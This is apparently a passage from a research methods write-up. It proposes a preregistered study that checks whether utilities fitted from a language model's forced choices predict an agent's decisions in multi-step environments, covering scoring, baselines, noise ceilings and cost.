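As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted utilities to a model's forced choices, recorded predictions for an agent in advance, and then scored those predictions. A researcher running such a study would first fit the item scores and loadings and publish them with a date. The fit should include some multi-step tasks, because the values that Abels and colleagues estimated from one-shot tests did not carry over to repeated games.

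The agent's task then has to include recognizable items. Suppose an agent finds the four tasks from the worked example in a queue and is told to finish any two. With a loading of 1.0, the utilities are 2 for metaphors, 1 for town names, −1 for unit conversion and −2 for word-sorting. The Bradley-Terry formula for lists then gives a 70% chance that the agent starts with metaphors, 26% for town names, 3% for unit conversion and 1% for word-sorting. If it starts with metaphors, that choice produces three pairs in which metaphors beat another item. The three pairs come from one decision, so together they should count as one observation.

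When an agent's tasks are less orderly, researchers need written rules for identifying its decisions. It is reasonable to count an item as an option only if it appeared in text the agent had already read, and to count a decision as made when the agent commits itself, for example by paying. The agent's instructions must also allow it to choose either option. Two people should apply the rules to the transcripts without seeing the estimated utilities, and report how often they agree.

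The researcher registers the probability for every type of decision, the main score (log loss with capped predictions), the number of runs, and how to handle refusals and unfinished runs. Refusals should have their own predicted probability, because they were unevenly distributed in the money-transfer experiment. The researcher should also register predictions for the same decisions from the baselines used for forced choices, such as the average utilities or another model's utilities, and from two others: a language model that reads only the instructions and guesses what the user would want, and a surface rule, such as choosing the first item listed, the cheapest, or the one that takes the fewest steps.

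A researcher can measure the noise ceiling for an agent by saving a run just before a decision, including the state of its files and websites, and continuing from there fifty times, much like repeating a forced-choice question. Fresh runs are still necessary, because continuations from one saved point share all their earlier steps.

The saved points also help the researcher find out why a prediction failed. At each one, the researcher can offer the model the same two items as an ordinary forced choice, keeping the transcript in context. If the forced choice has changed too, the earlier steps have shifted the model's preferences. If it still matches the published utilities but the agent does something else, the cause is the instructions or the use of tools. Mazeika and colleagues found little drift when a software task came before a forced choice, so the second result may be more common in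 software work.

A second round would use decisions from a few runs in each environment as anchor choices and predict those in the remaining runs. As with forced choices, the number of contexts matters most, so twenty environments with fifty runs each would be better than two with five hundred. Tim and co-authors spent about $150 on all their Petri runs, so short tasks should be affordable. Most of the work would be writing environments where either choice is acceptable and neither takes more steps.
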